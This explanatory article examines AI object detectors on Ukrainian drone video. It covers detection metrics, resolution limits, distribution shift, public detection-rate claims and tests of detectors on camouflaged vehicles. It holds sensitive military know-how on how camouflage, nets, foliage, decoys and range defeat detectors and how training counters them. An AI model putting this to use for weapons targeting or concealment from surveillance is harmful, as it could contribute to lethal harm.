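# Object detectors for drone video in Ukraine under camouflage, decoys, darkness and bad weather

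## How a detector reads drone video and the ways it can be wrong

An object detector is a trained model that draws boxes around the objects in a picture and gives each box a class, such as "truck" or "tank", and a confidence score. Ukraine has used detectors since 2022 to find Russian vehicles, troops and positions, first in footage from roadside cameras and then in far larger amounts of drone video. The drones film more than people can watch, analysts tire, and a vehicle seen from high up may be only a few pixels wide.

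Both armies hide their equipment and put out decoys, and even a single source can give conflicting accounts of how much these measures and bad weather harm detectors. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a Washington think tank's study based on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and manufacturers, lists among its key findings that AI software counters decoys and camouflage. It later describes decoys and camouflage, along with fog, rain, snow and night, as a pressing obstacle to automatic recognition. Both statements may be true, for different models in different conditions. To tell when each holds, readers need to know something about how a detector processes a frame and what people counted when they reported that it worked.

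### From frame to alert

A detector processes video as a series of still frames, each on its own. According to *A Comprehensive Review of YOLO Architectures in Computer Vision* (2023), early systems either ran a classifier hundreds or thousands of times on one image or first searched for promising regions and then classified each one. *You Only Look Once* (Redmon, Divvala and colleagues, 2015) introduced a detector that finds and classifies objects in one pass of a single network, fast enough for live video. Jocher, Qiu and colleagues (2026) claim in *Ultralytics YOLO26* that the descendants of this design, known as YOLO, are the most widely deployed real-time detectors in industry, but they build the current version, so they are not neutral. CSIS found that Ukrainian engineers rely on open-source vision software to save time and money, though it does not name the models.

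The software first resizes the frame. The original YOLO network, from 2015, took a square of 448 by 448 pixels. By default, the current software from Ultralytics, the company behind YOLO26, shrinks a frame until its longer side is 640 pixels, so a full-HD frame, 1,920 pixels wide, reaches the network at a third of its original width.

Next, the network extracts features by passing small filters over the picture in a series of layers. The early layers respond to edges and patches of tone, and the later ones to combinations of these. The picture grows coarser along the way, until each cell of a grid summarizes a patch of the original frame. The network then uses these cells to propose boxes around possible objects. In the 2015 version of YOLO, each cell of a 7 by 7 grid proposed two boxes, for 98 in all.

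The detector gives every box a score, which Redmon and colleagues defined as the probability that the box holds an object, multiplied by how well the box fits that object. They measured fit by intersection over union (IoU), the area that the proposed box and the true box share divided by the total area they cover. IoU runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. Multiplying the box's score by the probability of each class then gives a score for "truck", another for "tank" and so on. Several boxes may cover the same vehicle, so a clean-up step usually deletes all but the highest-scoring one.

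The last step is to apply the confidence threshold, the score below which the software discards a detection. Ultralytics sets it at 0.25 by default, and anything above it becomes an alert. A score of 0.9 does not necessarily mean that nine in ten such detections are correct, although people tend to read it as a probability. Training raised the score for boxes on real objects in the training images and lowered it towards zero for background, and the same score may mean something different on other images.

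In Ukraine, such models run either on servers or on the drone itself. The Avengers team in the defence ministry works with VEZHA, a system that carries live drone streams, and its models help to rank the streams by how much activity they show. According to the CSIS study, human operators still did most of the classifying and logging around the end of 2024. For use on drones, the Ukrainian company ZIR System sells a module about the size of a bar of soap which, by the company's account, detects a target and locks on to it from 1 km away. CSIS gives the general range of recognition as 300 m in earlier systems, 1 km on average now and 2 km in the best conditions. No published test accompanies these figures, and a range in metres means little without details of the lens.

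A drone with a trained detector carries a long list of numbers produced by training, while the training examples stay on the computer where it was trained. The detector responds to a truck only to the extent that the truck produces features like those of the trucks in the examples. In *Without GPS and constant communication*, a 2026 article by the Ukrainian news agency UNN, military analyst Oleksii Hetman describes the AI on board a drone as comparing the camera's image with examples uploaded beforehand, which is a loose description of a trained detector.

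### Misses, false alarms and the threshold

A missed detection is a real target that the detector does not report. A false alarm is a report of a target where there is none. A detector can also draw a box around a real vehicle but give it the wrong class, such as labeling a tank as a truck.

Suppose a stretch of video shows 50 vehicles. The detector makes 40 reports, of which 35 are correct and five are false, so it misses 15 vehicles. Recall, the share of real targets that the detector reports, is 35 out of 50, or 70%. Precision, the share of its reports that are real targets, is 35 out of 40, or 87.5%.

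Now someone moves the threshold and leaves the model and the footage alone. With invented but typical numbers, this happens:

| Threshold | Reports | Right | Missed | False alarms | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 25 | 24 | 26 | 1 | 48% | 96% |
| Middle | 40 | 35 | 15 | 5 | 70% | 87.5% |
| Low | 60 | 42 | 8 | 18 | 84% | 70% |

Lowering the threshold adds vehicles that scored weakly, along with bushes and ruts that scored about the same. Which row is best depends on the job. An analyst at a server can dismiss a false alarm in a second or two, so the low-threshold row may suit, at least until the alerts pile up. A drone that has lost its radio link has no operator to dismiss false alarms. A claim that a system finds 84% of vehicles is therefore of little use without the number of false alarms.

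Another weakness of precision is that it depends on how many targets there are to find. Take the middle row again, with the same amount of countryside in view but only 10 vehicles in it. The detector still finds 70% of them, which makes seven, and still raises five false alarms, so its precision falls from 87.5% to 58% even though the detector hasn't changed. Much real reconnaissance video shows fairly empty fields, while test collections tend to contain more targets. *Self-Supervised Real-Time Tracking of Military Vehicles in Low-FPS UAV Footage* (Kostiv, Adamovskyi and colleagues, 2025), from a Ukrainian defence ministry centre and the Ukrainian Catholic University, uses 119 clips from Telegram, X and YouTube, collected by looking mainly for videos with two or more vehicles. That was sensible for a test of tracking, but a detector's precision on such a collection would be higher than its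 precision over mostly empty ground.

Precision and recall also depend on how the scorer treats wrong classes. If four of the 35 right reports carried the wrong class, a scorer who required the right class would put precision at 77.5% and recall at 62%, while one who only asked for "vehicle" would leave both figures unchanged. Kostiv and colleagues sorted their clips into heavily armoured vehicles, lightly armoured or unarmoured ones and trucks, but the detector that fed their tracker had only one class. ZIR's classes include tanks, artillery, infantry, civilian cars and minivans. The harm from a wrong class varies widely in the field, since mistaking one armoured vehicle for another may matter little, but mistaking a civilian minivan for a military truck may get people killed.

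A system can ease the tradeoff between misses and false alarms by using more than one frame. A tracker links boxes that belong to the same object across frames, so the system can discard a patch of mud that scores highly in only one. ByteTrack, a well-known tracker, uses two score thresholds. It first matches high-scoring boxes to the objects it is already following, then keeps lower-scoring boxes that match any of the remaining objects. This can help it keep following a truck whose score drops briefly as it passes behind a tree.

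Linking vehicles between frames by the overlap of their boxes works best when little changes from one frame to the next, which is not the case when a server analyses drone video. Kostiv and colleagues explain that processing all 30 or more frames a second takes too much computing power and time, so such systems process only about five. If the camera has a 32-degree field of view and swings by 10 degrees a second, the scene moves by 2 degrees between processed frames, which is 40 pixels in a picture 640 pixels wide. A truck eight pixels long moves five times its own length, so its old and new boxes do not overlap. Their solution was a model that links vehicles by appearance and surroundings instead.

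### Average precision

Recall and precision depend on the confidence threshold, and changing it can change which of two detectors scores better. Researchers therefore prefer average precision (AP), which covers all thresholds. The evaluator sorts the detector's reports from most to least confident, then goes down the list and records the precision of the reports so far at each level of recall. AP is the average of those precisions over all levels of recall, on a scale from 0 to 100. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of AP over the object classes.

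The evaluator first has to decide when a predicted box counts as correct. Under the common loose rule, its IoU with the true box must be at least 0.5, and the resulting score is called AP50. The strict rule repeats the calculation at ten thresholds, from 0.5 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05, and averages the results. The strongest YOLO26 is much better than the 2015 YOLO, even though it scores 57.5 and the older model scored 63.4. The older score uses the loose rule on one collection of photographs, and the newer score uses the strict rule on another.

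Strict scoring penalizes position errors heavily when objects are small. If a detector's box is three pixels to the side of a true box eight pixels square, IoU is only 0.45. Even the loose rule requires 0.5, so the evaluator counts both a false alarm and a missed detection. The same error on a box 60 pixels square leaves IoU at 0.9. Neither error matters to an analyst who only wants to know which corner of the field to look at, so AP50 is a closer guide to usefulness than stricter scores. But AP50 doesn't show which confidence threshold people in the field have set.

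### Pixels on target

An object covers fewer pixels the farther it is from the camera. At distance d, a camera with a horizontal field of view θ sees a strip 2 × d × tan(θ/2) wide. With a 32-degree field of view at 1 km, the strip is 2 × 1,000 × tan 16°, or about 573 m wide. A thermal camera, which records emitted heat instead of reflected light, might have 640 pixels across that strip, so a 7 m truck seen from the side would be about 8 pixels long. In a daylight camera with the same view and 1,920 pixels across, the truck would be about 23 pixels long. At 2 km, both lengths halve.

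Real drones can put fewer pixels on the truck than the 8 in the example. CSIS lists the Mavic, made by the Chinese company DJI, among the most common drones at the front, but doesn't specify versions. One version with a thermal camera is the Mavic 3T. DJI lists its thermal resolution as 640 by 512 pixels and its diagonal field of view as 61 degrees. The horizontal field of view is then about 49 degrees, which covers a strip about 920 m wide at 1 km, so the truck spans 5 pixels. The example's 8 pixels match the Mavic 3T Advanced, which the reseller Wellbots lists with the same resolution but a narrower field of view, 41.2 degrees diagonally and about 33 horizontally.

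On the ordinary 3T, the number of pixels a daylight camera puts on a target depends heavily on its lens. If the full-HD video uses the whole width of the sensor, the wide camera puts about 9 pixels on the truck at 1 km and the zoom camera a little over 60. But the zoom camera sees a strip only about 210 m wide at that distance, so it is better for checking a suspicious object than for searching. The thermal camera's 28-fold zoom is digital, so it enlarges the pixels without adding any.

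Resizing can reduce detail further. When the software shrinks a frame from 1,920 pixels wide to 640, the truck goes from 23 pixels to 8, and the daylight camera loses its whole advantage over the thermal one. Software can avoid this by cutting the frame into tiles and running the network on each at full size. Ultralytics offers this as an option, off by default, but it requires at least six passes of the network for each full-HD frame instead of one.

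Very small objects can also fall between the points of the network's grid. Redmon and colleagues wrote in 2015 that coarse features made their detector weak on small objects. Jocher and colleagues describe a more severe form of the problem in later YOLO models. If an object is smaller than the finest grid step, which is 8 pixels in the standard models, its box may contain no grid point during training, and the model then learns nothing from it. YOLO26 has a new rule that guarantees every small object some grid points during training, but the rule can't add detail to a truck that is only five pixels across.

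CSIS reports that Avengers and its partners in Ukraine aim their models mainly at small, low-resolution objects and poor footage, since people can interpret the clear footage from low-flying Mavics themselves. Poor footage gives a detector little detail to work with, and Kostiv and colleagues point out that video streaming and compression degrade the picture further. Their tracker linked vehicles between frames almost as well when they shrank its input from 1,280 to 160 pixels wide, because the surroundings helped to tell one vehicle from another. But the tracker took its boxes from a separate detector, so the result does not show that vehicles can be detected in pictures that small.

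### Distribution shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the images a model was trained on and those it processes in use. The Avengers team encountered one after training models in 2022 on footage it had collected and labelled from fixed cameras along main roads. The models were useful while Russian columns were driving through northern Ukraine. Then Russian forces withdrew from there, equipment stopped moving freely in most areas, and the footage began to come from drones, with different angles, resolutions and object sizes. CSIS reports that the road footage and the models trained on it became less useful, but it doesn't say by how much.

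In response, the team set labelling rules that require recording details such as resolution and season. It also keeps a set of test images that does not overlap with the training set. For a given tank, the test images show it in other colours, in camouflage, hidden in a bush and with an anti-drone net. The team now builds many small models, each for one kind of footage, where earlier it might have tried to build one large one.

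Season alone can cause a shift. Of the clips that Kostiv and colleagues collected, 86% show summer and 14% winter, so a good average over the set could hide poor results in snow. After a shift, a threshold chosen on the old footage may also give a different balance of misses and false alarms. But a shift does not always ruin a detector. Redmon and colleagues trained theirs on photographs and tested it on artwork, where it beat older methods by a wide margin. The effect of a shift therefore needs to be measured case by case.

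### Four causes of error

**Too little signal reaches the camera.** Distance, darkness, fog and smoke all reduce the signal. A thermal camera also needs thermal contrast, a difference in apparent temperature between the vehicle and the ground around it, and a cold engine reduces that contrast. The detector then usually misses the vehicle. Lowering the detection threshold helps only if some trace of the vehicle remains in the picture.

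**Something covers the target.** Even with good light and plenty of pixels, the image may show a net or leaves instead of the target. A sharper camera then mostly adds detail to the cover, and detection depends on the parts of the target that stick out or show through.

**Something imitates the target.** An inflatable tank has the outline of a real one, so a detector trained to find tanks can box it with high confidence. Raising the confidence threshold helps little, because it removes the lowest-scoring detections first and a good decoy does not score low.

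**The target looks unfamiliar.** It is large, well lit and in plain view, but it has paint, patterns or added parts that were not in the training pictures. This is distribution shift in the object itself, and new training pictures address it more directly than they address the other three problems.

The four can occur in any combination in the field. A truck under a net at dusk, 2 km from the drone, is affected by at least two of them, and which one caused a miss cannot be determined from a count of missed vehicles alone.

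## What is publicly known about detection rates in Ukraine

The best-known figure for Ukraine's detectors is a bare count of this kind. In *Enemy equipment detected in 2 seconds*, Ukraine's Ministry of Defence claimed that Avengers can identify 70% of enemy vehicles and equipment in video streams and detect a single unit in 2.2 seconds. The ministry made the claim around the time of the London Defence Conference, in 2025 according to UNITED24 Media's *What Can Ukraine’s Battlefield AI Do?*, and news outlets have repeated both numbers.

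The ministry did not report the conditions for these detection rates, such as the weather, the distance from drone to vehicle, whether the drones filmed by day or night, or how many vehicles were under nets or trees. It also did not report the number of false alarms, which matters because a detector can reach 70% recall even on poor footage if its confidence threshold is low enough.

### Seventy percent of what

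Calculating recall requires knowing how many real targets are in the test footage, and the ministry has not explained how it counted them. *Ukraine's Defence Tech Ecosystem*, an article the ministry prepared for the government site Digital State UA, describes the ministry's dataset of enemy equipment as the world's largest with manual labels. People probably labelled the targets in the test footage too, in which case the recall calculation left out any vehicle hidden well enough to fool them.

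Suppose 100 vehicles are in view, the labellers notice 80, and the detector finds 56 of those 80. The ministry would report 70%, although the detector found only 56% of the vehicles in view. If it had also found one of the other 20, the scorer would have counted that as a false alarm.

It also matters whether the ministry counted vehicles or appearances of vehicles in single frames. A truck might stay in view for 20 processed frames, which takes four seconds at the five frames a second that Kostiv and colleagues give for such systems. A detector with a 10% chance of finding the truck in each frame, independently of the others, would find it at least once in 88% of cases (1 − 0.9²⁰). Real frames are not independent, because a net that hides the truck in one frame usually hides it in the next. The gain from repeated looks is therefore smaller, and probably smallest for the best-hidden vehicles.

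The 2.2-second figure is also unclear. It could be the time a vehicle spends on screen before an alert appears, or the time the servers need to process the video. The ministry wrote "in as little as 2.2 seconds" in the Digital State article, so it would be the fastest time, not the usual one.

The 70% figure reappeared in August 2026, when Ukraine's Ministry of Defence opened its training data to Ukrainian companies. The ministry's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models* gives it as the share of all enemy targets that the system detects in real time and helps to identify "both day and night". By then the system was processing more than 100,000 drone streams a month, and the labelled collection held 5 million frames showing infantry and aircraft as well as vehicles. Finding 70% of all targets would be a much better result than finding 70% of equipment, because a soldier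 covers far fewer pixels than a tank. But the ministry's later *Smart weapons* again gives 70% of enemy equipment, with the same 2.2 seconds, so the August figure looks more like the old number in looser wording than a new measurement. *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification* (Rozouvan, 2026), published by the defence publisher Janes, covered the August release and attributed the figure to the ministry, as UNITED24 Media did with the 2025 version. Neither reports an independent check.

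In September 2024, according to NV's *Ukraine uses AI tools to identify Russian equipment* (2024), Ukraine's Ministry of Defence announced that Avengers was detecting 12,000 pieces of enemy equipment a week. That comes to more than 600,000 a year, so the count almost certainly includes many vehicles more than once, and it does not show how much equipment Avengers missed. The ministry's *12 000 enemy targets are detected by the Ukrainian military weekly* added that training on new data was improving the detection of tanks camouflaged in forests, but gave no detection rates from before or after the improvement.

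The ministry's strongest claim about difficult conditions is in the Digital State article, which says Avengers can detect camouflaged vehicles even in fog, snow or low light. The article gives no detection rate for any of these conditions, so the claim could be true even if Avengers rarely detects such vehicles. UNN's *Ukraine and NATO have developed AI models for predicting UAV attacks* also cites a ministry statement of 28 August 2026 that AI saves up to 90% of the time people spend searching photos and videos for targets. That could be true at almost any detection rate, since software can speed up a search just by skipping empty footage.

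### How an average hides a failure

This table uses invented numbers for two detectors. Each finds 70% of vehicles overall when 80% of the vehicles appear in clear footage and the rest appear in fog, in darkness or under cover.

| | Found in clear footage | Found in poor footage | Average, 80% clear | Average, 50% clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 85% | 10% | 70% | 47.5% |
| Detector B | 75% | 50% | 70% | 62.5% |

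Detector A finds 10% of the vehicles in poor footage, but it averages 70% because poor footage is 20% of the mix and it finds 85% of the vehicles in the rest (0.8 × 85 + 0.2 × 10 = 70). The two detectors' averages differ only when the mix changes, as it might between July and November. Someone who knows the 70% average but not the mix can't tell which detector is better in winter.

Because the mix of footage is unknown, the 70% figure may also understate Avengers' detection rate on ordinary video. According to CSIS, the VEZHA team reserves its later, more resource-intensive analysis for difficult footage, and the 70% could come from that stage.

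The ministry could probably produce separate rates. Avengers' labelling rules already require a record of season and resolution, and Brave1 Dataroom, a government store of training data that concentrates on aerial targets, holds images from varied weather, times of day and sensors. The ministry has an obvious reason not to publish such rates, because Russian units could use them to learn when they are hardest to find.

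A false-alarm total would give away much less than detection rates would. At 100,000 streams a month, even one false alarm per stream would mean more than 3,000 a day for analysts to dismiss. The CSIS study gives a false-alarm figure of 1.6% for Ukraine's Zvook network of microphones, which listens for drones and missiles, but no such figure for any detector that works on images.

### Recognition range

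The other widely quoted numbers are the CSIS study's recognition ranges, which rose from 300 m to an average of 1 km and a best case of 2 km. With the thermal camera from the earlier example, the truck that is 8 pixels long at 1 km would be about 26 pixels long at 300 m. So if the camera stayed the same, detectors came to recognise targets from less than a tenth of the pixel area they once needed. Better lenses and sensors could produce the same gain in range without any change in the model, and CSIS does not separate the two effects.

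Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the study, lists the three distances among its key findings without naming an interviewee. Her chapter on target recognition gives only one detection range, the 1 km that ZIR System claims for its own module. None of these distances comes with a detection rate, so "recognises targets at 1 km" could mean that the module recognises nine trucks in ten at that distance, or only an occasional truck on a clear day.

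Some users are enthusiastic. In *Знайшов*, a Ukrainian-language article for Radio Svoboda, Vasyl Martyshchenko quotes a speaker who calls it "super" that the AI can detect a target from a kilometre away and put a square on it when the person watching may not see it at all. That agrees with CSIS's average, but users remember successes like this and usually don't notice missed vehicles, so their testimony will tend to overstate recall.

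Some other published distances are for guidance rather than detection. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) covers the Lupynis, an attack drone from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, and the drone's AI takes control for the last 500 m. In the version that CSIS saw, the pilot found a truck on the screen and flipped a switch, and software then followed the chosen patch of pixels. The software did not need to recognize the patch as a truck, which is the harder part when the picture is poor.

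CSIS also reports that such guidance raises the share of drone strikes that reach their target from 10–20% to 70–80%, and several of its interviewees from different organisations confirmed those numbers. These figures do not measure how many vehicles a detector finds, although the upper one is similar to Avengers' 70%. In most such strikes a person had already picked the target, and the figures exclude vehicles that nobody noticed.

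### Two statements about camouflage

The CSIS study makes conflicting statements about camouflage. In the chapter on target recognition, Bondar supports the key finding that AI-powered software "counters decoys and camouflage" by arguing that models trained on combat footage do not tire and pick up distinctions that people miss, so they can identify decoys and camouflaged targets. She names no system, interviewee or experiment here, and bases the argument on what such models should be able to do. A few paragraphs later, she writes that these technologies are still in the early stages of deployment in Ukraine and limited to basic recognition and tracking.

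At the start of the same chapter, she writes that target recognition works well in controlled surroundings but becomes less precise in real war. She adds that decoys and camouflage confuse both drone operators and algorithms, and that when bad weather or darkness weakens the cameras, a system may have to fall back on radar or sound, which have their own limits. Elsewhere she explains that the Ukrainian military is approaching autonomy in small steps, partly because sensors malfunction in harsh weather and camouflaged or fast-moving targets are hard to track. She names no source for these passages either.

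On balance, the evidence better supports the claim that camouflage remains an obstacle. CSIS reports that engineers frequently retrain their models on new footage to keep up with decoys and camouflage, which they would hardly need to do if software had solved the problem. According to the key finding itself, the models need continuous updates as the enemy refines its methods.

The two claims are also about different things. A detector can beat a human analyst at finding camouflaged vehicles and still miss most of them. If a tired analyst finds two hidden vehicles in ten and the detector finds four, then AI does counter camouflage, but it still misses six. Avengers' test images include hidden tanks, so the team probably knows how many its models miss, but it hasn't published the number.

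### Reports of failure

The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) concluded that neither the Russian nor the Ukrainian army was using AI drones at scale in early June 2025, and that promises of an immediate revolution were premature. Its sources on scale include the CSIS study, so the two reports are not independent evidence on that point.

A Ukrainian manufacturer who had been testing machine-vision drones for almost two years said in May 2025 that the technology was still "raw" and worked "mediocrely" on the tactical drones used along the front. Guidance normally worked on longer-range fixed-wing drones, but on quadcopters it had trouble following moving targets. The cameras on first-person-view (FPV) drones, small attack drones that a pilot steers through a video feed, could not recognise targets at 500 m.

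That is half the average range CSIS published in the same year, and a quarter of its best. The camera may account for much of the difference. An FPV drone needs a wide view for flying. If that view is 100 degrees across, a plausible value, the camera sees a strip nearly 1,200 m wide at a distance of 500 m. In a picture 640 pixels wide, a 7 m truck would then be about 4 pixels long. CSIS adds that many FPV drones still send analog video, which is cheap and reliable but has poor resolution. A reconnaissance drone with a narrow lens could put several times as many pixels on the same truck from twice the distance. The manufacturer's and CSIS's figures may therefore both be right, but for different drones.

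The Institute for the Study of War also describes a video published in January 2024 in which a Lancet-3, a Russian attack drone with automatic target lock, fixed on an armoured vehicle, then veered off at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. The institute's analysts found footage of Lancets hitting artillery and rocket launchers but none of them attacking camouflaged targets. Such footage can show that an error happens but not how often, because both armies choose which videos to release and have little reason to publish their misses.

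The assessment of scale is out of date. In *Smart weapons*, the ministry counts more than 70 systems with AI and computer vision already in use with Ukrainian units and more than 200 companies producing AI-enabled drones, and NPR reports that dozens of units fly the Lupynis. In December 2026 Rob Lee of the Foreign Policy Research Institute, an American think tank, said that automatic target recognition on Russian drones remained imperfect and made a significant number of errors, according to UNN's *An expert explained how the Russians plan to gain an advantage* (2026). The report contains no error rate.

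### The nearest independent measurement

Documented test results are available only for detectors that Ukraine did not build. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) tested freely available models on military footage from STORE, a European Defence Fund project. The team comes from TNO, a Dutch research institute that has also run a camouflage experiment, and from seven other European institutes and companies, several of them arms makers. They tested models built by others, so they had no product of their own to promote.

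The test set has 80 videos. The team used 3,316 frames from them, containing 10,683 labelled objects, about half of them people and half vehicles. The vehicles include T-62 and T-72 tanks, BMP-1 infantry fighting vehicles and two kinds of self-propelled howitzer, all Soviet designs. Trees or rain partly obscure some of the objects, and some of the footage shows snow. The footage is not public, so none of the models can have been trained on it.

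The researchers compared eight model families. Six belong to the YOLO line, and the other two, RT-DETR and D-FINE, use transformers, a type of network that weighs every part of the picture against every other part. None was trained on military data. The researchers tested each model as downloaded, already trained on everyday photographs, and again after further training on VisDrone, a civilian collection of drone images from Chinese cities and suburbs. To make the comparison possible, they merged all classes into "person" and "vehicle", so models were not penalized for labelling a tank as a van.

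The models as downloaded had an AP50 of between 13 and 19 on the aerial footage. Further training on VisDrone raised the score of every model family, and a version of RT-DETR did best, rising from 17.5 to 27.1. The same training made the models worse on footage from ground level, where most photographs are taken, and the largest YOLO11 dropped from 26.7 to 10.6.

Object size made an even larger difference. The team counted an object as small if it covered less than 32 by 32 pixels, which includes the 8-pixel truck at 1 km. No model scored above 10 on small objects seen from the air by the stricter score, which averages over ten overlap thresholds. On objects larger than 96 by 96 pixels, with air and ground footage combined, the best downloaded version in each family scored between 50 and 59.

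The scoring method accounts for part of the low scores. The labelled boxes included the gun barrel, but models that had never trained on tanks sometimes boxed only the hull and turret. For a tank seen from the side with a 7 m hull and 2.5 m of barrel beyond it, such a box has an overlap of 7 / 9.5, or 0.74. It fails five of the ten steps in the stricter score but passes the 0.5 rule, so the barrel can't explain an AP50 of 27. Liezenga and colleagues concede that this error may not matter in the field, where detecting the vehicle is the main thing, and that a more lenient overlap threshold might have been closer to military needs.

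The air footage is also limited. It consists of 654 frames from 13 videos, all from one military site in Fontevraud-l'Abbaye, France, while all the ground footage comes from near Kongsberg, Norway. Frames from the same video look much alike, so the footage covers far fewer than 654 separate situations. The camera angle changed together with the country and the climate, so it is impossible to tell how much of the gap between air and ground comes from the angle.

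None of this gives an estimate for Avengers. The 5 million frames in the ministry's collection come from the battlefield, many of them from the same kinds of drones that the models are later used with. Liezenga and colleagues conclude from their results that such in-domain training is still crucial, but they did not train any model on STORE, so they can't say how much it would add. The rise from 17.5 to 27.1 shows that even civilian images from the right angle help a good deal. The crews in Fontevraud, however, were not hiding from drones that might kill them, and the footage of them had not passed through a jammed radio link. Their training should give the Ukrainian models an advantage over the ones in the benchmark, but battlefield conditions should make their task harder, and nobody has published the size of either effect.

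The scores also measure different things. Avengers' 70% is recall at one unknown threshold, while AP covers all thresholds. Two detectors that both find 70% of the vehicles, and never find the rest, can have very different APs. If precision is 87.5% at every recall level up to 70%, AP is 61. If it is 30%, AP is 21, which is lower than the best air result in the benchmark.

Among the downloaded models in the benchmark, the larger ones scored higher, but small attack drones carry cheap chips that limit how large a model they can run. CSIS reports that Ukrainian teams found small models far more accurate on drone footage than one comprehensive model. These results may differ because the Ukrainian models were specialised as well as small, whereas the small and large models in the benchmark had much the same general training. Specialised training may make up for a small network as long as the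 drone's footage resembles the training data.

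## Nets, branches and tree cover

A truck under a net or cut branches doesn't look like most of the trucks in a training set. The cover hides parts of the vehicle, which researchers call occlusion. It also gives the visible parts the colours and texture of the surroundings, so the vehicle has low contrast against the field or tree line behind it. Most covers do both, but the two effects lead to different errors.

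### Missing parts and matching tones

A detector trained on photographs of uncovered tanks gives a high score where its later layers find a familiar combination of parts, such as the hull's outline, the turret, the barrel and the wheels inside the tracks. Branches over the turret and a net that hangs to the ground hide several of these parts at once, so the score may fall below the confidence threshold. If the detector still reports the vehicle, it may get the class wrong, because the net may cover the parts that distinguish one armoured vehicle from another.

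Partial cover also makes the box less accurate, much as the unboxed gun barrels did in the STORE tests. If branches hide the rear 40% of a tank and the detector boxes only the front, the IoU is 0.6. That passes the loose rule but only three of the ten steps in the strict one.

Accuracy can fall quickly as more of the object is hidden. *SilvaScenes* (2025), a study of photographs taken inside natural forests, tested how well a model traced the outlines of trees behind leaves and branches. The model's mAP was 30.2 points lower for trees that were a quarter to half hidden than for trees less than a quarter hidden, and 56.5 points lower for those at least three-quarters hidden. Average recall fell much less, by about 12 and 28.5 points, so the model still found many of the badly hidden trees but traced them poorly. These numbers do not carry over to tanks filmed from above, but they suggest that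 a detector can still find an object when too much of it is hidden to trace its shape accurately.

Low contrast affects the first layers of the network, whose filters respond to differences in tone between neighbouring patches. On a scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white), a dark truck at 90 on grass at 150 differs from its background by 60, so its edge stands out if the grass itself varies by about 15. A cover at 145 reduces the difference to 5, and the edge is lost in the grass even though nothing blocks the camera's view of the truck's shape. *A Survey of Camouflaged Object Detection and Beyond* (Xiao, Hu and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar reason for the failure of older software, which relied on hand-designed measures of texture, brightness and colour. Camouflage reduces those differences, so the older methods worked only in simple scenes with uniform backgrounds. Trained networks can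 learn to detect fainter patterns, but they need large labelled datasets to do so.

Close up, a net hides parts of a truck, and the camera sees the rest through the holes. As distance grows, the net increasingly just lowers the truck's contrast. At 1 km, with the 32-degree view from the earlier example, one pixel of a full-HD picture covers about 30 cm, more than a typical hole, so each pixel mixes net and truck. If the truck's tone is 90 and the net fills 70% of the area and matches the grass at 150, the mixed tone is 0.7 × 150 + 0.3 × 90 = 132. The difference in tone between the truck and the grass shrinks from 60 to 18, which is close to the variation in the grass.

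Unlike nets, trees stand apart from the vehicle, so what they hide depends on where the drone is. If evenly spread leaves let a camera directly overhead see 40% of the ground, a camera looking at 60 degrees from the vertical looks through twice as much foliage and sees 0.4², or 16%. As the drone moves, it looks through different gaps. Repeated looks should therefore help more with a truck under trees than with one under a net, which hides much the same parts from one second to the next.

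### An experiment with camouflaged vehicles

The most detailed public measurement of how such covers affect a military detector comes from Radboud University and TNO, the Dutch institute that took part in the STORE tests. For *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026), Stein, Eker and colleagues trained the Grounding DINO detector on 360 photographs of uncamouflaged military vehicles, 24 for each of 15 types. The detector had already learned from several large general image collections, so it mainly had to learn the vehicle types from these photographs.

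For the test, the researchers gathered 303 photographs of camouflaged vehicles from the public web. They found these for only seven of the 15 vehicle types, including the Leopard 2, M1A2 and T-90 tanks and the M109 and PzH 2000 self-propelled howitzers. In 93 photographs the vehicles were covered by foliage, in 141 by netting and in 69 by multispectral camouflage, which is meant to hide them from thermal cameras and other sensors as well as from the eye. Another 190 photographs showed the same seven types without camouflage.

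Under the strict rule, the detector scored 86.6 mAP on the uncovered vehicles and 56.8 on the camouflaged ones. It scored lowest on vehicles camouflaged with foliage, at 54.1, followed by netting at 60.4 and multispectral camouflage at 75.4.

Stein and colleagues state that the difficulty lay in telling vehicle types apart, so the 30-point drop doesn't mean that the detector missed 30% more vehicles. Most of the photographs are ground-level close-ups in which the vehicle stays easy to see. Six of the seven types have a hull, turret, barrel and tracks, so the detector could box a Leopard 2 perfectly and still lose points by calling it an M1A2. The drop would matter much less to an analyst who only wants to know whether there is armour in a tree line.

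Stein and colleagues attribute the smaller loss from multispectral camouflage to its changing the vehicle's surface but leaving most of its contours intact, while branches and nets break up the silhouette. But the test sets also differed. The researchers found multispectral photographs for only four types: the Leopard 2, the M1A2, the CV90 infantry fighting vehicle and the Fennek wheeled scout car. Neither howitzer was among them, so the detector had fewer similar-looking vehicles to confuse.

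Real photographs of camouflaged vehicles are scarce, so the team tried generating some. It used Qwen Image Edit, a generative model that edits pictures from written instructions, on training photographs of uncovered vehicles. The instructions were to add branches, hay, moss, nets, tarpaulin, hessian or multispectral patterns without changing the vehicle or the scene. The team then trained new detectors on mixtures of real and edited pictures. It trained others on photographs overlaid with evenly spaced black bars, set at a random angle and covering 20% to 40% of the image.

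| Training pictures | Uncovered | All camouflaged | Foliage | Netting | Multispectral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncovered vehicles only | 86.6 | 56.8 | 54.1 | 60.4 | 75.4 |
| One quarter with black bars | 87.5 | 62.6 | 58.6 | 68.5 | 71.2 |
| One quarter edited | 87.7 | 69.9 | 74.2 | 74.8 | 70.9 |
| One quarter edited, tuned model | 86.1 | 67.5 | 68.9 | 74.3 | 76.5 |
| One half edited, tuned model | 85.6 | 64.9 | 62.9 | 72.3 | 79.8 |

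Each figure is the mean of three training runs. The evaluator calculates the score for all camouflaged vehicles by ranking the detections from all 303 photographs in a single list, not by averaging the three scores beside it. The overall score can therefore be lower than all three, as it is for the pictures from the untuned model.

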